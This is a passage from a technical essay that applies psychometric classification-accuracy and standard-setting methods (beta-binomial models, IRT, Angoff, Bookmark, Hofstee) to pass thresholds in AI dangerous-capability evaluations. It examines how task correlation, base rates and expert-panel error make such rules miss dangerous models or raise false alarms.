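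When ρ can't be estimated, the developer has to assume a range. For tasks that share a codebase, network or source text, 0.1 to 0.5 is reasonable, given the implied values for the three benchmarks and the upper limit from repeated runs. Near-copies need higher values, since ρ can reach 0.9 for questions built from the same rule. For tasks in separate environments, 0 to 0.1 seems fair, and the upper end allows for a common grader or common settings. If nobody recorded how the tasks are related, 0.2 is a sensible working value, with checks at 0.05 and 0.5. These ranges are judgements, because the evidence comes mostly from question sets and not from dangerous-capability batteries.

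The next table applies the beta-binomial model to the five-of-ten rule across this range.

| ρ | Effective number | False alarm at 0.3 | Miss at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 15.0% | 4.7% |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 19.5% | 8.7% |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 22.5% | 12.1% |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 26.1% | 17.1% |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 28.3% | 20.7% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 30.2% | 25.3% |

The miss rate rises fastest when the correlation is low. Raising the correlation from 0 to 0.1 adds more than seven percentage points, while raising it from 0.3 to 0.5 adds fewer than five. If the true correlation is 0.3, a developer who assumes 0.2 underestimates the miss rate by about a sixth, and one who assumes independence underestimates it by more than three-quarters.

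## Estimating how many models a rule misclassifies

The error rates so far describe one model at a time, but a developer or regulator who tests many models will also want to know how many a rule misclassifies. Licensing bodies have long asked the same question about their candidates. They use two measures, which Lee and Harris (2025) define in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*. Classification accuracy is the share of candidates whose result matches their true status, and classification consistency is the share who would get the same result on two equivalent tests.

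Measuring a rule's accuracy requires defining each model's true status. *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components* gives the example of a subject in which students are competent if they have mastered at least 70% of the learning objectives. A student who has mastered 72% is competent but may still fail an exam that covers only some of the objectives. For a k-of-n rule, a model's true status depends on whether its success probability over all tasks of the relevant kind is at least that of the borderline model.

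### Why consistent verdicts can be wrong

Consistency is easier to measure because it takes only a second test, while nobody can observe a model's true status directly. But two tests also agree when both are wrong. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) makes this point about judges of AI agents, who can agree perfectly on a distorted result if their input is distorted. It cites a review of agent benchmarks in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of airline booking tasks. Such an agent would presumably get the same undeserved score on every rerun.

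Local dependence has a similar effect. Suppose half of all models have a success probability of 0.3 and half 0.7. The share that the five-of-ten rule misclassifies is the average of its two error rates, which is 9.9% if tasks are independent and 21.6% if the task correlation is 0.2. Consistency depends on whether the second battery reuses the simulated network, or whatever else the tasks in the first battery share.

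| Tasks | Accuracy | Consistency, same network | Consistency, new network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 90.1% | 82.7% | 82.7% |
| ρ = 0.2 | 78.4% | 83.8% | 66.5% |

Correlation lowers the rule's accuracy by almost 12 percentage points but slightly raises its consistency between two batteries on the same network, because a model that is unusually good with that network benefits on both. The gap between consistency and accuracy grows as the batteries get longer. Two batteries of a thousand tasks each on one network would agree about 98% of the time, but accuracy would be only 82%.

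Consistency can also be high because almost everybody gets the same result. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance and dividing by the largest possible improvement on chance. *Correcting for Bias in Single-Administration Decision Consistency Indexes* (Brennan and Lee, 2006) reports results for a simulated 20-task exam. Raising the cut from 12 to 18 increases consistency from 77.5% to 96.6%, but kappa falls from 0.51 to 0.28 because nearly all candidates fail both times at the higher cut.

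### Huynh's method and its extension

Few candidates sit an exam twice, so psychometricians worked out how to estimate both measures from one sitting. Huynh Huynh's 1976 method assumes that each candidate's count is binomial and that success probabilities follow a beta distribution across candidates. This gives the same beta-binomial formula used earlier, but the spread now represents differences in ability between candidates rather than luck in the choice of battery.

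The calculation starts with the mean m and variance s² of the candidates' counts on n tasks. These give a reliability coefficient called KR21, an estimate of the share of the variance that comes from real differences between candidates:

$$KR_{21} = \frac{n}{n-1}\left[1-\frac{m(n-m)}{n s^2}\right].$$

The parameters of the beta distribution follow from it:

$$a+b = \frac{n(1-KR_{21})}{KR_{21}}, \qquad a = \frac{m}{n}(a+b).$$

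In Brennan and Lee's exam, the mean is 10 out of 20 and KR21 is 0.714, so a and b are both 4. The analyst then computes the binomial probability F(p) that a candidate with success probability p reaches the cut, and averages over the fitted beta curve g(p). With the borderline at c,

$$\text{accuracy} = \int_0^c [1-F(p)]\,g(p)\,dp + \int_c^1 F(p)\,g(p)\,dp,$$

$$\text{consistency} = \int_0^1 \left[F(p)^2 + (1-F(p))^2\right] g(p)\,dp.$$

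This works only for tasks that count equally and end in a pass or a fail. Livingston and Lewis (1993), in *Estimating the Consistency and Accuracy of Classifications Based on Composite Scores*, extended the approach to other kinds of score, and a journal version followed in 1995. They convert the real test into an imaginary one made of equally difficult pass-or-fail tasks with the same reliability r. The length of the imaginary test is

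$$\tilde n = \frac{(m-\min)(\max-m) - r s^2}{s^2(1-r)},$$

where min and max are the lowest and highest possible scores. The analyst rounds this to a whole number, fits a beta distribution and continues as before.

The result depends heavily on r. In the half-and-half population with ρ = 0.2, the count has a mean of 5 and a variance of 9.88, of which 4 comes from ability. The correct reliability is therefore 0.40, and the formula gives 3.6 tasks, the same as the effective number calculated earlier. But KR21 for the same scores is 0.83, which makes the formula give ten tasks, as if they were independent. KR21 is too high because it counts variance from a model's luck with the network as variance from ability. The correlation between scores on two batteries built in separate environments would give the right value of r.

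Deng (2011), in *Evaluating IRT- and CTT- based methods of estimating classification consistency and accuracy*, confirmed in simulations that the choice of reliability coefficient matters. The Livingston–Lewis method systematically underestimated classification consistency with the widely used Cronbach's alpha. It did noticeably better with stratified alpha, which accounts for groups of questions.

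### Item response theory and the Lord–Wingersky recursion

Item response theory (IRT) allows every task its own difficulty. In a common version, a candidate of ability θ passes task i with probability

$$P_i(\theta) = c_i + \frac{1-c_i}{1+e^{-a_i(\theta-b_i)}}.$$

The difficulty b_i and the sharpness a_i mean the same as in the testlet model, and c_i is the chance that a very weak candidate passes.

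Lawrence Rudner's method is for exams with a cut set on the ability scale. It treats a candidate's estimated ability as normally distributed around the true value, with the standard error from the IRT model, and calculates how much of that distribution lies on the wrong side of the cut.

A k-of-n rule sets its cut on the count, so it calls for the method that Lee (2008) describes in *Classification Consistency and Accuracy for Complex Assessments Using Item Response Theory*. This method needs the distribution of the count at each ability level. Listing every pattern of passes and failures is hopeless for long tests, since 40 tasks have about a trillion patterns. The Lord–Wingersky recursion, published in 1984, avoids this by adding one task at a time. If $f_{i-1}(x)$ is the probability of x passes on the first i − 1 tasks, then

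$$f_i(x) = f_{i-1}(x)\,[1-P_i(\theta)] + f_{i-1}(x-1)\,P_i(\theta).$$

A candidate has x passes after task i if it had x before the task and failed it, or had x − 1 and passed it. For example, suppose a candidate's success probabilities on three tasks are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. After the first task, the probabilities of zero and one pass are 0.1 and 0.9. After the second, the probabilities of zero, one and two passes are 0.05, 0.50 and 0.45. After the third, the probability of exactly two passes is 0.45 × 0.8 + 0.50 × 0.2, or 0.46. The probability of three is 0.09, so a two-of-three rule flags this candidate 55% of the time.

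Adding up the probabilities of all scores at or above the cut gives the chance of a flag at ability θ. Lee then averages this chance over abilities, using either an estimated distribution for the whole population or the individual candidates' estimates. The two methods gave very similar results in his data.

Lathrop (2015), in *Practical Issues in Estimating Classification Accuracy and Consistency with R Package cacIRT*, applied both IRT methods to a 46-question test that more than 2,800 students had taken. Estimated accuracy was 87.9% with Rudner's method and 87.5% with Lee's. Despite these similar estimates, 192 students passed or failed depending on whether the cut applied to estimated ability or to the number of correct answers. *Classification Consistency and Accuracy Indices for Simple Structure MIRT Model* (2025) also reports close agreement among five methods, including these two.

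On a mathematics test taken by 500 pupils, Lee's IRT models gave estimates of about 91% for accuracy and 88% for consistency, while the Livingston–Lewis method gave 90% and 85.5%. Lee attributes most of the gap to different definitions of an equivalent test. Under the IRT methods, it is a repeat with tasks of exactly the same difficulty, while under the binomial methods it is a fresh random draw of tasks. Developers usually need the second definition, so the IRT figures are somewhat optimistic for their purposes.

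| Method | Input | Treatment of local dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Huynh | Mean and variance of counts | Assumes none, so counts it as ability |
| Livingston–Lewis | Score distribution and a reliability coefficient | Depends on the coefficient |
| Rudner | Task parameters, ability estimates and their standard errors | Assumes none |
| Lee | Task parameters and abilities | Assumes none |

Analysts can adapt Lee's method to grouped tasks by running the recursion within each group for many values of that group's random shift, averaging the results, and then combining the groups. To do this, they need an estimate of how much the shifts vary, which they can't get from a small battery.

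### What happens when the analysis ignores local dependence

The half-and-half population shows that the estimates can be misleading. With independent tasks, Huynh's method estimates an accuracy of about 80%, but the true figure is 90%. The estimate is too low because the beta curve puts many models near the cut, where this population has none. Wilcox, in *A Cautionary Note on Estimating the Reliability of a Mastery Test*, found in real data that this kind of poor fit can seriously distort the results. With ρ = 0.2, the estimate rises to about 88% while true accuracy falls to 78%, so someone using this method to compare the two batteries would choose the less accurate one.

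Deng's simulations found the same pattern with better-fitting models. Local dependence reduced true accuracy, and all three methods in the study, including Livingston–Lewis and Lee's, overestimated it. Estimates of consistency changed very little. Lu (2010), in *Impacts of Local Item Dependence of Testlet Items with the Multistage Tests*, simulated pass/fail exams that adjust their difficulty to the candidate in stages. Accuracy fell as the dependence grew stronger or affected more of the questions, and an analysis that ignored the dependence overestimated accuracy.

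*Testlet effects on pass/fail decisions under competing rasch models* compared the verdicts of a simple IRT model with those of one that allows for testlets. The two agreed on 91.5% to 100% of candidates in simulations, and on 99.5% in real data from PISA, the international school survey, with 29 questions in nine testlets. Switching models would therefore change few verdicts, but this agreement is weak evidence of how many verdicts are right, because both models use the same answers and a candidate who was lucky with a reading passage may well pass under both. Under a k-of-n rule, the verdict depends only on the number of tasks passed, so the choice of statistical model affects only the error rate that the developer reports.

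### Base rates

Accuracy also depends on the base rate, the share of tested models that are capable. The next table shows how the five-of-ten rule performs in populations with different base rates. As before, harmless models have a success probability of 0.3 and capable ones 0.7.

| Capable models | ρ | Misclassified | Capable among flagged | Capable among unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 14.0% | 41% | 0.6% |
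| 10% | 0.2 | 25.2% | 26% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 0 | 9.9% | 86% | 5% |
| 50% | 0.2 | 21.6% | 76% | 19% |
| 90% | 0 | 5.8% | 98% | 33% |
| 90% | 0.2 | 18.0% | 97% | 68% |

If one model in ten is capable, most flags are false alarms even when tasks are independent. Among 1,000 models, the rule flags 95 of the 100 capable ones and 135 of the 900 harmless ones. When tasks are correlated with ρ = 0.2, it flags 83 capable models and 235 harmless ones.

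In this population, a rule that never flags anything would classify 90% of models correctly, compared with 86% for the five-of-ten rule at its best, but it would miss every dangerous model. Lee and Harris describe the same problem in exams. If 95% of candidates are competent, an examiner who passes everyone is right 95% of the time but passes every incompetent candidate. A single accuracy figure is a poor summary when one kind of error matters more, so developers should report the two error rates separately.

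The bottom rows of the table are more worrying for safety. As models improve, the base rate of capable models rises, so a low score becomes less reassuring. When nine in ten models are capable and ρ is 0.2, about two-thirds of the models the rule does not flag are capable, even though it still misses 17% of capable models.

The exact score is more informative than the verdict, but correlation makes both less informative. With a base rate of 10% and independent tasks, a model that passes seven of ten tasks has a 77% chance of being capable. With the same base rate and ρ = 0.2, a model that passes all ten has only a 75% chance.

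Emons, Sijtsma and Meijer, in *On the Consistency of Individual Classification Using Short Scales*, studied tests of at most 15 questions that clinicians use to decide who needs treatment. They found that such tests could classify at most half of the people with the required certainty. The ten-task battery has the same weakness. At a base rate of 50%, it can classify 66% of models with at least 90% certainty if tasks are independent, and 36% if ρ is 0.2.

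### Too few models to form a population

All of these methods were built for exams with hundreds or thousands of candidates. *Statistical Inference for two Reliability Indices in Mastery Testing* (Huynh, 1979) gives standard errors and minimum sample sizes for the estimates. A developer with a private set of dangerous tasks may have results from only a few dozen models, many of them successive versions of one another.

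Public benchmarks come closest to an exam. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* used answers from thousands of AI models to estimate task parameters that carried over reasonably well to newer models and unfamiliar model families. An earlier project tried to estimate up to 15 separate abilities from 395 models, and its statistical model fitted the data very badly. A few dozen models can't support that kind of analysis, and running thousands of models through tasks that take hours each would be too expensive.

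Even the base rate is hard to estimate. If a developer knew the true status of 30 unrelated models and 3 were capable, the 95% Wilson interval for the base rate would run from 3.5% to 25.6%. Across that range, if tasks are independent, the share of flagged models that are truly capable runs from 19% to 69%.

Huynh's method may also fail to give a valid estimate. If five successive models pass 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6 of the ten tasks, their counts vary less than binomial chance alone would produce. KR21 is then negative, which makes the estimated parameters of the beta distribution negative too, although they must be positive. Wilcox warns of such inadmissible estimates in ordinary exams, and they are more likely when the candidates are nearly identical.

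#### Earlier models and checkpoints

Developers can still use older models as examples of harmless ones if many people have used them for a year without serious harm, although safeguards may have prevented the harm. If the rule flags several of these models, its false-alarm rate is probably high. Estimating the miss rate requires models known to be dangerous, which are scarcer. Mythos 5.1 could serve as one for a new CB-1 battery. Neither it nor its successor could serve as one for CB-2, since Anthropic judges that both fall short of that threshold.

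Checkpoints, which are snapshots of a model saved during training, cover a range of abilities with little extra effort and show how the count rises as the model improves. They are poor substitutes for independent candidates because they share training data and probably many peculiar strengths and weaknesses. If these peculiarities have a correlation of 0.8 between any two checkpoints, twenty checkpoints provide about as much information as 1.2 unrelated models.

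Another exam method from 1976, by Subkoviak, computes consistency without population data by treating each candidate's observed share of passed tasks as their true success probability. Brennan and Lee found it biased. In their 20-task example with the cut at 12, it estimated consistency at 80.2% when the true value was 77.5%. The traditional adjustment, which pulls each score towards the group average, overcorrected and gave 74.9%. A smaller adjustment was almost exact, but it requires the group's average and reliability, and therefore population data.

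#### A prior over ability

A developer can also assume a distribution of ability. Lathrop's software accepts a theoretical distribution in place of candidates' answers, and Lee and Harris describe drawing 100,000 simulated candidates from a normal distribution. Drawing that many reduces random error in the simulation but adds no information about real models.

For a single new release, the natural choice is a Bayesian prior, a statement of how likely each level of ability is before the test. The developer could base it on the previous model's ability, the usual improvement between releases, and results on other benchmarks. But with a short, correlated battery, the prior largely determines the answer. Suppose a model passes four of ten tasks, one short of a flag, and ρ is 0.2. A prior probability of 10% that the model is capable would fall to 6%, 50% would fall to 38%, and 90% would fall only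 to 85%. A developer with a commercial interest in a low figure shouldn't choose the prior alone, and it would be better to publish the result for several priors.

#### Error rates at stated abilities

The remaining option is to leave out the population and report how often the rule flags a model at each ability level. Lee and Harris call such figures conditional and recommend them for judging how precise the classification is at a particular level, which the overall figures can't show. In Lee's data, accuracy was lowest for candidates near the cut.

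For the five-of-ten rule, a developer would report the miss rate at an ability of 0.7 as 4.7% to 25.3%, the range given earlier for ρ between 0 and 0.5, and would give corresponding ranges for other abilities. These figures stay valid when the next generation of models is stronger, provided the tasks and the correlation stay the same. To work out from them how likely a flagged model is to be dangerous, a regulator also needs an estimate of the base rate.

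This seems the best basis for a safety rule, with a few base rates added as scenarios. It doesn't require inventing a population, and it keeps misses separate from false alarms. However, the developer has to specify a borderline model's success probability on these particular tasks, which none of the methods above can supply.

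## How expert panels decide where the cut belongs

Exam boards have the same problem. They can't determine from scores alone how a barely competent doctor would do on a given set of questions, so they ask a panel of experts and calculate the passing score from the panel's answers. Cizek (1996), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Setting Passing Scores*, defines this process, called standard setting, as following "a prescribed, rational system of rules or procedures" to reach a number that separates levels of performance. He uses measurement theorist Michael Kane's distinction between the performance standard, which is the minimally adequate level of performance, and the passing score, which is the point on the scale that represents it. Anthropic's definition of CB-1 capabilities is a performance standard in this sense, and k is a passing score.

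Early practitioners thought of the cut as an unknown quantity that a good enough procedure would find. In 1978 the education researcher Gene Glass argued that attempts to derive one were either "blatantly arbitrary" or built on arbitrary premises. Most specialists have since stopped believing in a true cut, but they still set cuts. The National Academies' *Setting Achievement Levels* (2017) reports the experts' view that setting a standard is a policy decision, which can be wise or unwise but not right or wrong. It also cites a comparison by Richard Jaeger, in which different methods gave inconsistent results on the same test under similar conditions. *An NCME Instructional Module on Setting Performance Standards* (Cizek, Bunch and Koons, 2004) notes that the panel usually only recommends a cut, which a board with the authority to set it can accept, adjust or reject.

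This applies only partly to dangerous capabilities. How much help to an attacker counts as "significant" is a policy question, but the panel must also predict how many of ten particular tasks a model giving that much help would pass. That prediction can be wrong no matter how carefully the panel follows the procedure.

### Methods that judge the tasks

In 1971, William Angoff described the most widely used method. In his original version, a panellist imagines a minimally acceptable person, decides for each question whether that person would answer it correctly, and counts the yeses. In a footnote, Angoff suggested estimating a probability instead, and nearly everyone uses that version. According to *Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method*, panellists who struggle to estimate the probability are told to imagine 100 borderline students and judge how likely the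 group is to answer correctly. The organisers average the estimates for each question and add up the averages.

Suppose six specialists in network intrusion apply the method to a ten-task battery. They first agree on a description of the borderline model, for example one just capable enough to help a person with basic technical training complete an attack on a medium-sized company. Each then estimates that model's probability of success on every task. These are their average estimates.

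| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 4.60 |

The panel has to round 4.6 to a whole number of tasks. Cizek advises rounding up, because a candidate with 16 points hasn't met a pass mark of 16.5. That gives k = 5, the five-of-ten rule. In an exam, rounding up protects the public from unfit candidates, but in a capability test it makes misses more likely.

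Correlation between tasks doesn't affect the sum, so panellists can ignore shared codebases and graders when they make their estimates. But the sum is the borderline model's average score, and about half its scores will be lower. The five-of-ten rule flags this model 53% of the time if the tasks are independent. For ten equally difficult tasks with the same sum, it flags the model 52% of the time if the tasks are independent and 50% if ρ is 0.2.

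Correlation does make the borderline model more likely to fall far below the cut. In the battery of equally difficult tasks, this model passes two or fewer tasks 9% of the time if the tasks are independent, and 25% of the time if ρ is 0.2. When experts set the threshold at five tasks, the test catches a model at the threshold only about half the time, though someone who hears about the threshold may well assume that the test will catch it. Catching such a model more often requires a separate decision to lower the cut.

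Robert Ebel's 1972 method also accounts for how much each task matters. Panellists group the questions, usually by three levels of difficulty and four of relevance, and estimate what percentage of each group a borderline candidate would get right. The cut is the average of these percentages, weighted by the number of questions in each group. In Cizek's example, five panellists set the cut for a 100-question test at 75.26%, which rounds up to 76 correct answers. Critics object that a test shouldn't contain questions of doubtful relevance, and that panellists may find it hard to separate relevance from difficulty.

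The idea is attractive for AI batteries, where one task may be the main obstacle to an attack and another a routine step, but the cut is still a plain count of tasks passed. Suppose a panel expects the borderline model to pass 70% of four essential tasks and 30% of six supporting ones. The sum is again 4.6, which rounds up to a cut of five, and a model could reach that by passing only supporting tasks.

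*Angoff anchor statements* (Burr, Zahra and colleagues, 2017) proposes that judges consider what every candidate ought to achieve instead of how difficult a question is for some subgroup. Jaeger's method is similar. Judges decide whether every examinee should be able to answer each question, and the cut is the lowest of the median results from the groups with a stake in the exam. Using the lowest cut is lenient in an exam but cautious in a test for danger. For AI models, the panel would decide which tasks any dangerous model must be able to do. If it identified four such tasks out of ten, though, the natural rule would be to require those four, which is different from requiring any four.

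Leo Nedelsky published an older method for multiple-choice tests in 1954. Panellists mark the options that a borderline candidate would recognise as wrong, and the method assumes the candidate guesses at random among the rest. If the candidate can rule out two of five options, the success probability is one third. The method can't produce probabilities between 0.5 and 1, which may be why its cuts tend to be low. To use it, a developer would also have to assume that models guess at random when unsure.

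The Bookmark method, introduced in 1996, spares panellists from estimating a probability for every question. They receive the questions in order of measured difficulty, easiest first, and place a marker where they think the borderline candidate's chance of success falls below a set level, usually 67%. In the simplest item response model, a candidate of ability θ has that chance on a question of difficulty b when

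$$\theta = b + \ln\frac{0.67}{0.33} = b + 0.708.$$

The analyst calculates the ability θ from the marked task, then works out how many tasks a model of that ability would pass on average. Suppose ten tasks have difficulties that rise in steps of 0.5 from −2.25 to 2.25. A panellist who places the marker after the fourth task, which has a difficulty of −0.75, implies an ability of about −0.04 and an expected score of 4.9, which rounds to a cut of five. The cut is higher than the four tasks before the marker because a borderline model also passes some of the harder tasks.

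Cizek and colleagues report arguments for using 50% instead of 67%. If the marker stayed in the same place, the expected score in the example would fall to 3.7. Panellists might move the marker to compensate, but it is unclear how well they can tell the two levels apart. The need for measured difficulties is a greater obstacle for AI testing, because measuring them requires running many models on the battery. A developer could instead order the tasks by how long they take skilled people, but shorter tasks aren't always easier for models.

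### Errors in the panel's estimate

The six specialists' individual totals might be 3.6, 4.1, 4.4, 4.7, 5.1 and 5.7. These average 4.6 and have a standard deviation s of 0.74. For a panel of m people, the usual standard error of the cut is

$$SE = \frac{s}{\sqrt{m}},$$

which is 0.30 tasks here. The corresponding 95% interval runs from about 3.8 to 5.4, so after rounding up, other panels of the same kind might reasonably have chosen four, five or six. This error is smaller than the scatter in one model's score, which has a standard deviation of 1.4 tasks even if the tasks are independent. But the scatter is different on every test, whereas a misplaced cut shifts the verdicts on all models in the same direction.

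As Cizek notes, citing Jaeger, the formula assumes that the organisers draw the judges randomly and independently, which they seldom do. Panellists on AI capabilities may be even less independent than examiners. They may come from the same few organisations, have read the same system cards, and base their idea of a borderline model on whichever model they used last. If everyone's total contains a shared error with standard deviation τ, the true standard error is

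$$\sqrt{\tau^2 + \frac{s^2}{m}}.$$

We can estimate s from the panel's disagreement, but not τ, because a mistake that every panellist makes doesn't cause disagreement. If τ is also 0.74, the true standard error is 0.80, not the 0.30 given by the usual formula. With sixty panellists the formula would give 0.10, but the true standard error would still be 0.75.

Discussion can make the problem worse. Cizek prints the estimates of 13 judges for a ten-question test, before and after a second round. Their average rose from 72.6% to 73.8%, which gives a cut of eight questions. The standard error calculated from the judges' averages fell from 1.9 percentage points to 1.3 because the judges agreed more, but their estimates weren't necessarily more accurate. *Insights into the Angoff method* describes an earlier study in which discussion without test results reduced the variation between judges but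 not the gap between their estimates and candidates' actual success rates. Discussion can also push a panel towards a more extreme position if its members already lean that way, though private voting and a structured discussion reduce the effect.

A panel's average can hide a lot of disagreement about individual questions. After the second round, the 13 judges' estimates for the question they considered hardest still ranged from 40% to 90%. According to *An inexpensive retrospective standard setting method based on item facilities*, judges may have very different ideas of the borderline candidate, and novice judges' estimates tend to drift towards the mean.

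The National Research Council's *Setting Reasonable and Useful Performance Standards* (1999) cites research in which panellists had trouble estimating success rates, particularly for hypothetical borderline students, and warns that even a small constant error adds up over a whole test. If the six specialists overestimate the borderline model's chance of success by 0.1 on each task, its true expected score is 3.6, not 4.6. With ten equally difficult, independent tasks, the five-of-ten rule would then flag it only 27% of the time.

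Developers can check for this kind of error more easily than exam boards can. Before the panel considers the hypothetical model, its members could predict the success rates of several existing models, and the developer could then run those models many times on the same tasks. Consistent overestimates would be a good reason to retrain the panel or correct its figures. However, a panelist who predicts existing models well may still misjudge a stronger one.

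### The dispute over the Angoff method

The best-known criticism of the Angoff method concerned the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a survey of what American schoolchildren know. Its governing board had defined three achievement levels, Basic, Proficient and Advanced, and in 1992 it used a version of the Angoff method to set most of the cuts for mathematics and reading. A panel of the US National Academy of Education evaluated the results with four field studies, each involving more than 1,000 students. Shepard, Glaser and colleagues (1993), in *Setting Performance Standards For Student Achievement*, reported the panel's conclusion that the levels were unreasonably high and its advice to stop using the method. Viadero (1993), in *Yet Another Report Assails NAEP Assessment Methods*, described the report as the sharpest criticism so far of the newer ways of measuring or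 interpreting NAEP results.

The panel called the method "fundamentally flawed" because it depended on judgements that were virtually impossible to make. The panel also objected to how the board had used the method. The process had not ensured agreement on the descriptions of the levels before the judges set the cuts, and the cuts were inconsistent with one another. The board had also adjusted the mathematics cuts by one standard error, which the panel thought implied a precision they didn't have.

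Edward Haertel, a measurement specialist, later explained that the task is so hard because judges have to infer what skills a question requires, compare them with the skills of an imaginary group of students, and turn the comparison into a percentage. The imaginary students have exactly the skills in the official description, and no real student does, so experience with real students isn't enough to guide the judges. Mark Reckase, who had helped run the sessions, replied that people do complex mental tasks every day and that complexity only determines how much training they need. He added that the judges had relevant experience and extensive training and were confident they had done the job well, and he saw no solid evidence that they hadn't.

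The judges' confidence is weak evidence that they were accurate, though Reckase is right that a difficult task isn't necessarily an impossible one. The National Research Council sided with the critics in 1999, finding the results unbelievable partly because so few students reached the Advanced level. The governing board had already rejected the panel's cuts for the 1996 science test. Its committee recommended changing seven of the nine, without documenting how it had decided. The Council also noted that questions requiring written answers typically led to higher cuts than multiple-choice questions. This suggests that the cut for an AI battery that mixes question sets with long agentic tasks may depend partly on the mix.

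Despite the criticism, the governing board used the Angoff method until 2005, and the National Academies describe it as still widely used in professional licensing. Licensing panels have an easier job because their members have usually worked with many new doctors or nurses and know roughly what a weak one can do. Nobody has comparable experience with borderline dangerous models. Haertel's objection is therefore stronger for AI, especially since a model can be excellent at one step of an attack and very bad at the next.

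### Methods that judge the performers

The National Research Council wanted future panels to consider judging larger samples of students' work instead of making question-by-question estimates. Several methods start with real candidates. In the borderline group method, people who know the candidates pick out those on the border between competent and incompetent, and the cut is that group's median score. Cizek notes that these groups are often too small and that judges may fill them with candidates they don't know well enough to classify.

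For AI models, this would mean finding some that are borderline on other evidence, such as trials of how much they help people. Opus 4 was arguably one, since Anthropic could neither confirm nor rule out that it had reached the ASL-3 threshold. If it were the only model in the borderline group, the cut on the Deloitte battery would be its score of 17 instead of 27. But Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had released under ASL-2, scored 18, so on this evidence no cut on that battery would separate the borderline model from a weaker one. An Angoff panel could have missed this problem, because its members judge questions without seeing how known models perform.

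In the contrasting groups method, judges divide candidates into those they consider competent and those they don't. The analyst plots the share of candidates judged competent at each score and often sets the cut where the smoothed share reaches 50%. The analyst can instead choose the cut that minimises the overall harm from wrong decisions.

The 50% point depends on the mix of harmless and dangerous models in the sample. Suppose the tasks are independent, and harmless models pass each one with probability 0.3 and dangerous models with probability 0.7. If half the sample is dangerous, dangerous models make up 50% of those scoring five. If a tenth is dangerous, they don't reach 50% until a score of seven. A cut at seven gives a false-alarm rate of 1.1% but misses 35% of dangerous models. A developer whose collection is mostly old, harmless models would get this result unintentionally, and might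 have no dangerous models to include.

Borderline regression comes from medical exams in which candidates move through a series of practical stations. Examiners at these stations often give an overall grade as well as a detailed score (Homer and Russell, 2021, *Conjunctive standards in OSCEs*). The analyst fits a line that predicts scores from grades, and the predicted score for a "borderline" grade becomes the station's pass mark. Because the analyst fits the line to all candidates' results, the method works even if few candidates are borderline.

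The same approach could set the pass mark for a single AI task. Experts would read transcripts of many attempts and grade each as clearly inadequate (0), borderline (1) or clearly dangerous (2), while a separate grader scored the same attempts against a rubric. If the fitted line were 30 + 25 × grade, the pass mark would be 55, the predicted score for a borderline attempt. Grading transcripts seems a more natural job for a biosecurity expert than estimating probabilities for an imaginary model, though fluent writing might sway the grades. This method doesn't determine how many tasks a model must pass. Homer and Russell propose a further regression for that.

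#### Hofstee's compromise

Willem Hofstee's method combines judgements about the test and its consequences. Each panellist states the lowest and highest acceptable cuts and the lowest and highest acceptable failure rates. The organisers average the answers and draw a line from the lowest cut and highest failure rate to the highest cut and lowest failure rate. The chosen cut is where this line crosses the curve showing the actual failure rate at each possible cut. Sometimes the line and the curve don't cross, in which case the method doesn't produce a cut.

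For AI models, the panel would set limits on the share of models flagged. Suppose it accepts cuts from four to seven tasks and flag rates from 10% to 50%. Since an unflagged model corresponds to a failing candidate, the line runs from a cut of four and a flag rate of 10% to a cut of seven and a flag rate of 50%. If 50% of earlier models passed at least four tasks, 30% at least five, 20% at least six and 10% at least seven, the line meets the curve of these pass rates at a cut of about 5.3.

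Some medical schools keep Hofstee's method in reserve for when an Angoff result looks unreasonable. It would be a mistake to use it as the main method for setting a safety threshold, because the number of models a company is willing to restrict has no bearing on how many are dangerous. Cizek and colleagues quote a similar rule from American testing standards for professional licensing, that the required performance should depend on what the job demands and should not be adjusted to control how many people pass. A limit on flags would also do the most harm as models improve, because the flag rate should then rise.

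### Expert scores as thresholds

AI developers often skip the panel and use human scores as the threshold. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, did this openly for a Chinese medical benchmark in which each case has 30 yes-or-no criteria. They sampled 285 cases, had physicians answer them, and had other physicians grade the answers. The answers met 2,904 of 8,550 criteria, an average of 10.19 per case, which Zheng and colleagues rounded to a threshold of k = 10. A model gets no credit for an answer that meets fewer than ten criteria.

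Zheng and colleagues compare their cut of ten to the borderline group and contrasting groups methods, but nobody had classified the physicians as borderline or as competent and incompetent, as those methods require. The cut is the average of a mixed group, with 80 residents among the 135 physicians in the writing and grading pool. The median was nine, so at least half of the physicians' own answers fell short of the cut. The cut also depends on which cases remained after the benchmark's designers removed those on which AI models did well. Zheng and colleagues say that ten is "not a universal clinical safety threshold", but it is a reasonable enough documented reference point for comparing models.

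In its Opus 4 assessment, Anthropic set the danger threshold for the virology questions with images at 22.1%, the average score of the human experts SecureBio had tested. The figure is low partly because an answer counts only if it includes every correct option and no wrong one.

The Deloitte battery also used expert performance but was far more demanding. A model exactly as good as the typical expert would match or beat the expert answers on about half of the questions, if ties are rare. If the questions were independent, it would reach 27 of 33 less than twice in ten thousand attempts. The same model would reach the virology test's threshold about half the time. "Expert level" can therefore mean very different things within one assessment, depending on how the developer turns it into a number.

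There is little reason to expect the average expert score to match the score of a borderline dangerous model. Even if a model had to replace an expert to be dangerous, which is roughly the case for CB-2 because it concerns models that can substitute for scarce experts, the right comparison would be the weakest expert who could still do the job, not the average one. ASL-3 and CB-1 concern help for people with basic training, who might need much less than an expert's knowledge to become dangerous. If so, a threshold set at the expert average is too high, and the test misses dangerous models.

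A threshold set at the expert average could also be too low. A virologist who scores 22% on a written test can usually also handle samples, notice contamination and repair a failed experiment. The score is not evidence that a model has these skills, so a model with the same score may be much less useful to an attacker. Treating the expert average as the borderline therefore has to be justified by an analysis of the threat. The average is probably popular because it is easy to measure and hard to dispute.

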